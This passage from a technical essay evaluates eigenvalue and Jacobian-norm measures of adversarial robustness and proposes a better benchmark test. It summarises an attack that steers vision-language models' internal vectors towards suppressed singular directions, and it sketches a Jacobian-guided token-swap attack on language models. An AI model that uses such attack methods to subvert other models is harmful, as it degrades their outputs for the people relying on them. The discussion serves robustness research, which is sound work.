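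The near-zero eigenvalues behind VGG16's huge average reciprocal probably come from pictures on which the network is almost certain. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for a similar value of 24,510.91 from a ResNet18 on MNIST. The average reciprocal is unstable even without such extremes. In two evaluations that Zhang and colleagues report for a CW-trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average eigenvalue differs by about 6% (0.77 and 0.82), but the average reciprocal differs by 50% (124.61 and 186.46).

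VGG16 may still be more robust than the others, since both attacks did worst against it. However, high confidence can also weaken PGD, which follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. That gradient can round to zero when a network is nearly certain. CW avoids this problem by using logits, but it was less successful than PGD on all four networks in this setup, so a low CW success rate is weak evidence of robustness. A stronger attack on the logit gaps would help show whether VGG16 is more robust.

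Comparisons between datasets are even less reliable. ResNet18 had an average eigenvalue of 5.95 on chest X-rays and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the CW attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet images.

The metric doesn't save time either. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report these running times for 500 pictures, without stating the unit:

| Network | CLEVER | PGD | CW | Eigenvalue, with gradients | Eigenvalue, outputs only |
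|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 24.65 | 83.48 | 96.12 | 267.13 | 66.16 |
| ViT-B-16 | 41.19 | 233.70 | 172.08 | 309.73 | 379.22 |

With gradients, the eigenvalue takes 3.2 times as long as PGD on ResNet18 and 1.3 times as long on ViT-B-16. A likely reason is that it needs the gradient for each of 100 classes, while PGD takes 20 gradient steps. The version that uses only outputs is faster than PGD on ResNet18, but its estimates are far too low, as the section on power iteration explained. (The factor of 2 missing from the study's Theorem 3 doesn't affect any of these results, because they come from computed eigenvalues and not from the bound.)

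### Small singular values in vision-language models

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) studies newer models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. It locates a weakness in the smallest singular values of the network's weight matrices, whereas the spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value.

The attack in that paper changes the picture so that the vectors entering selected layers point towards the right singular vectors that those layers shrink most. It can also push each layer's output away from its value for the clean picture. The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, with 100 ImageNet pictures per setting and the question "What is shown in the image?". Each attack took 1,000 gradient steps and could change each colour value by at most 0.002 to 0.005.

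Success was measured by comparing the answers before and after the attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, ROUGE-L, a score for shared wording, was 30.5% to 97.9% lower than under the best of six existing attacks. The largest extra reduction was 18.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and only 3.1% on Gemma 3. Steering Qwen2.5-VL's vectors towards the top singular vectors instead changed the answers much less.

This doesn't conflict with the emphasis on σ1, because the singular values belong to different matrices. Suppose a layer has weights diag(1, 0.001) and receives the vector (5, 0). An attack that changes this vector to (0, 5) moves it into the direction that the layer suppresses, so the output falls from (5, 0) to (0, 0.005). The layer's input changes by (−5, 5). Almost all of the change in output comes from the −5, which lies along the top singular vector and removes the signal that the layer would have passed on.

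A tiny change to the picture must also cause a large change in the vector that reaches the layer. The integral formula for a network's output shows that this requires the Jacobian from the pixels to that layer to have a large spectral norm somewhere along the path. The study didn't measure that Jacobian or the one from pixels to logits. It suggests controlling small singular values as well as large ones.

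The paper's explanation of the differences between models is less convincing. It attributes Qwen2.5-VL's weakness to having the highest proportion of nearly zero singular directions, but by its own counts LLaVA-1.5 ranks higher. The smallest singular value is below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's weight matrices, 24.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 12.2% of Gemma 3's. These figures count matrices with at least one tiny singular value, so they don't show how many each matrix has.

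### Language models and discrete inputs

Text, unlike a picture, can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. Power iteration can estimate the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the next-token logits with respect to these embeddings. This norm measures how strongly small movements in embedding space can affect the logits, but someone who can only type text has to jump from one token's embedding to another's.

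In the three-unit network, suppose that the input, (1, 1), is a token's embedding and that the only other tokens are at (1.6, 1) and (1, 0.4). Moving to either of them leaves the prediction at A, even though the boundary with B is 0.5 away. The top singular vector points towards (1.6, 1), but moving there raises all three logits by 1.8, which leaves every probability unchanged. A vocabulary with a token at (1, 1.6) would let an attacker change the prediction to B, although the Jacobian at (1, 1) would be the same.

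An attacker can still use the Jacobian to choose token replacements. If e is the current embedding and e′ a possible replacement, J(e′ − e) estimates the effect of the swap. The attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by this estimate and run the model on the most promising candidates, though the estimate may be poor when e′ is far from e. The spectral norm is less useful because v1 usually doesn't point towards any token.

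In language models, σ1 also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing by 10 at the network's first step leaves the model's outputs unchanged but shrinks its Jacobian to a tenth. A comparison between language models would therefore need to express σ1 relative to the distances between token embeddings.

A low value is also harder to interpret for a language model. Adding the word "not" to a question should change the answer, so a good language model must be very sensitive to some small edits. An attacker who wants a harmful answer can rewrite the whole prompt, and a bound on small changes doesn't cover that. The next-token Jacobian describes only one step of an answer that may be hundreds of tokens long.

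The measure applies more directly where part of the input is continuous, such as audio or the images given to vision-language models. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their method currently requires too much computation for models with billions of parameters, and their experiments cover only image classifiers.

### A more convincing test

A good test needs many networks, and *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) comes much closer to this than the Fisher study. It covers all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small image networks trained the same way. Each network was attacked on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method, 40 steps of PGD, and two attacks from AutoAttack: an adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps, and Square, a random search with 5,000 steps that doesn't use gradients. The limits on perturbation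 size ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and the fast gradient sign method was also tested with larger ones.

The Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian, averaged over 2,560 pictures, had a strong rank correlation with accuracy under attack for small perturbations but not for larger ones. One likely reason is that the linear approximation fails further from the picture. Another is that none of these networks had adversarial training, so large perturbations may fool nearly all of them on nearly every picture, leaving tiny differences in accuracy to decide the ranking.

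The study therefore supports Jacobian norms as a measure of sensitivity to very small changes. Jung and colleagues didn't test the spectral norm, which can range from about a third of the Frobenius norm to its full value when there are ten classes. They also didn't divide the Jacobian norm by the margin, so differences in logit scale may have weakened the correlation.

A natural next study would use the 98 defended networks on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 track. For each correctly classified picture, a researcher could divide the margin by σ1 of the centred Jacobian. Because that track limits the change to each colour value, the researcher should also divide each logit gap by the 1-norm of its gradient and keep the smallest result. Measuring at a few nearby points as well would reveal networks whose gradients are small only at the picture itself.

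The attacks would have to adapt to each defence, for example by replacing steps that hide the gradient. They would also have to use several perturbation sizes, so that accuracy isn't close to zero for most networks. The margin-adjusted values should predict the results better than simpler measures such as clean accuracy, the margin alone and the length of the loss gradient.

A rank correlation is weaker evidence when it is computed from fewer networks. If a measure were unrelated to robustness, Kendall's correlation would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for four networks and 0.07 for 98. The second figure assumes that the networks are independent, which is too optimistic for a leaderboard where many entries share an architecture, a training method or extra data. Resampling whole families of related networks, instead of single networks, would give more realistic error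 bars.
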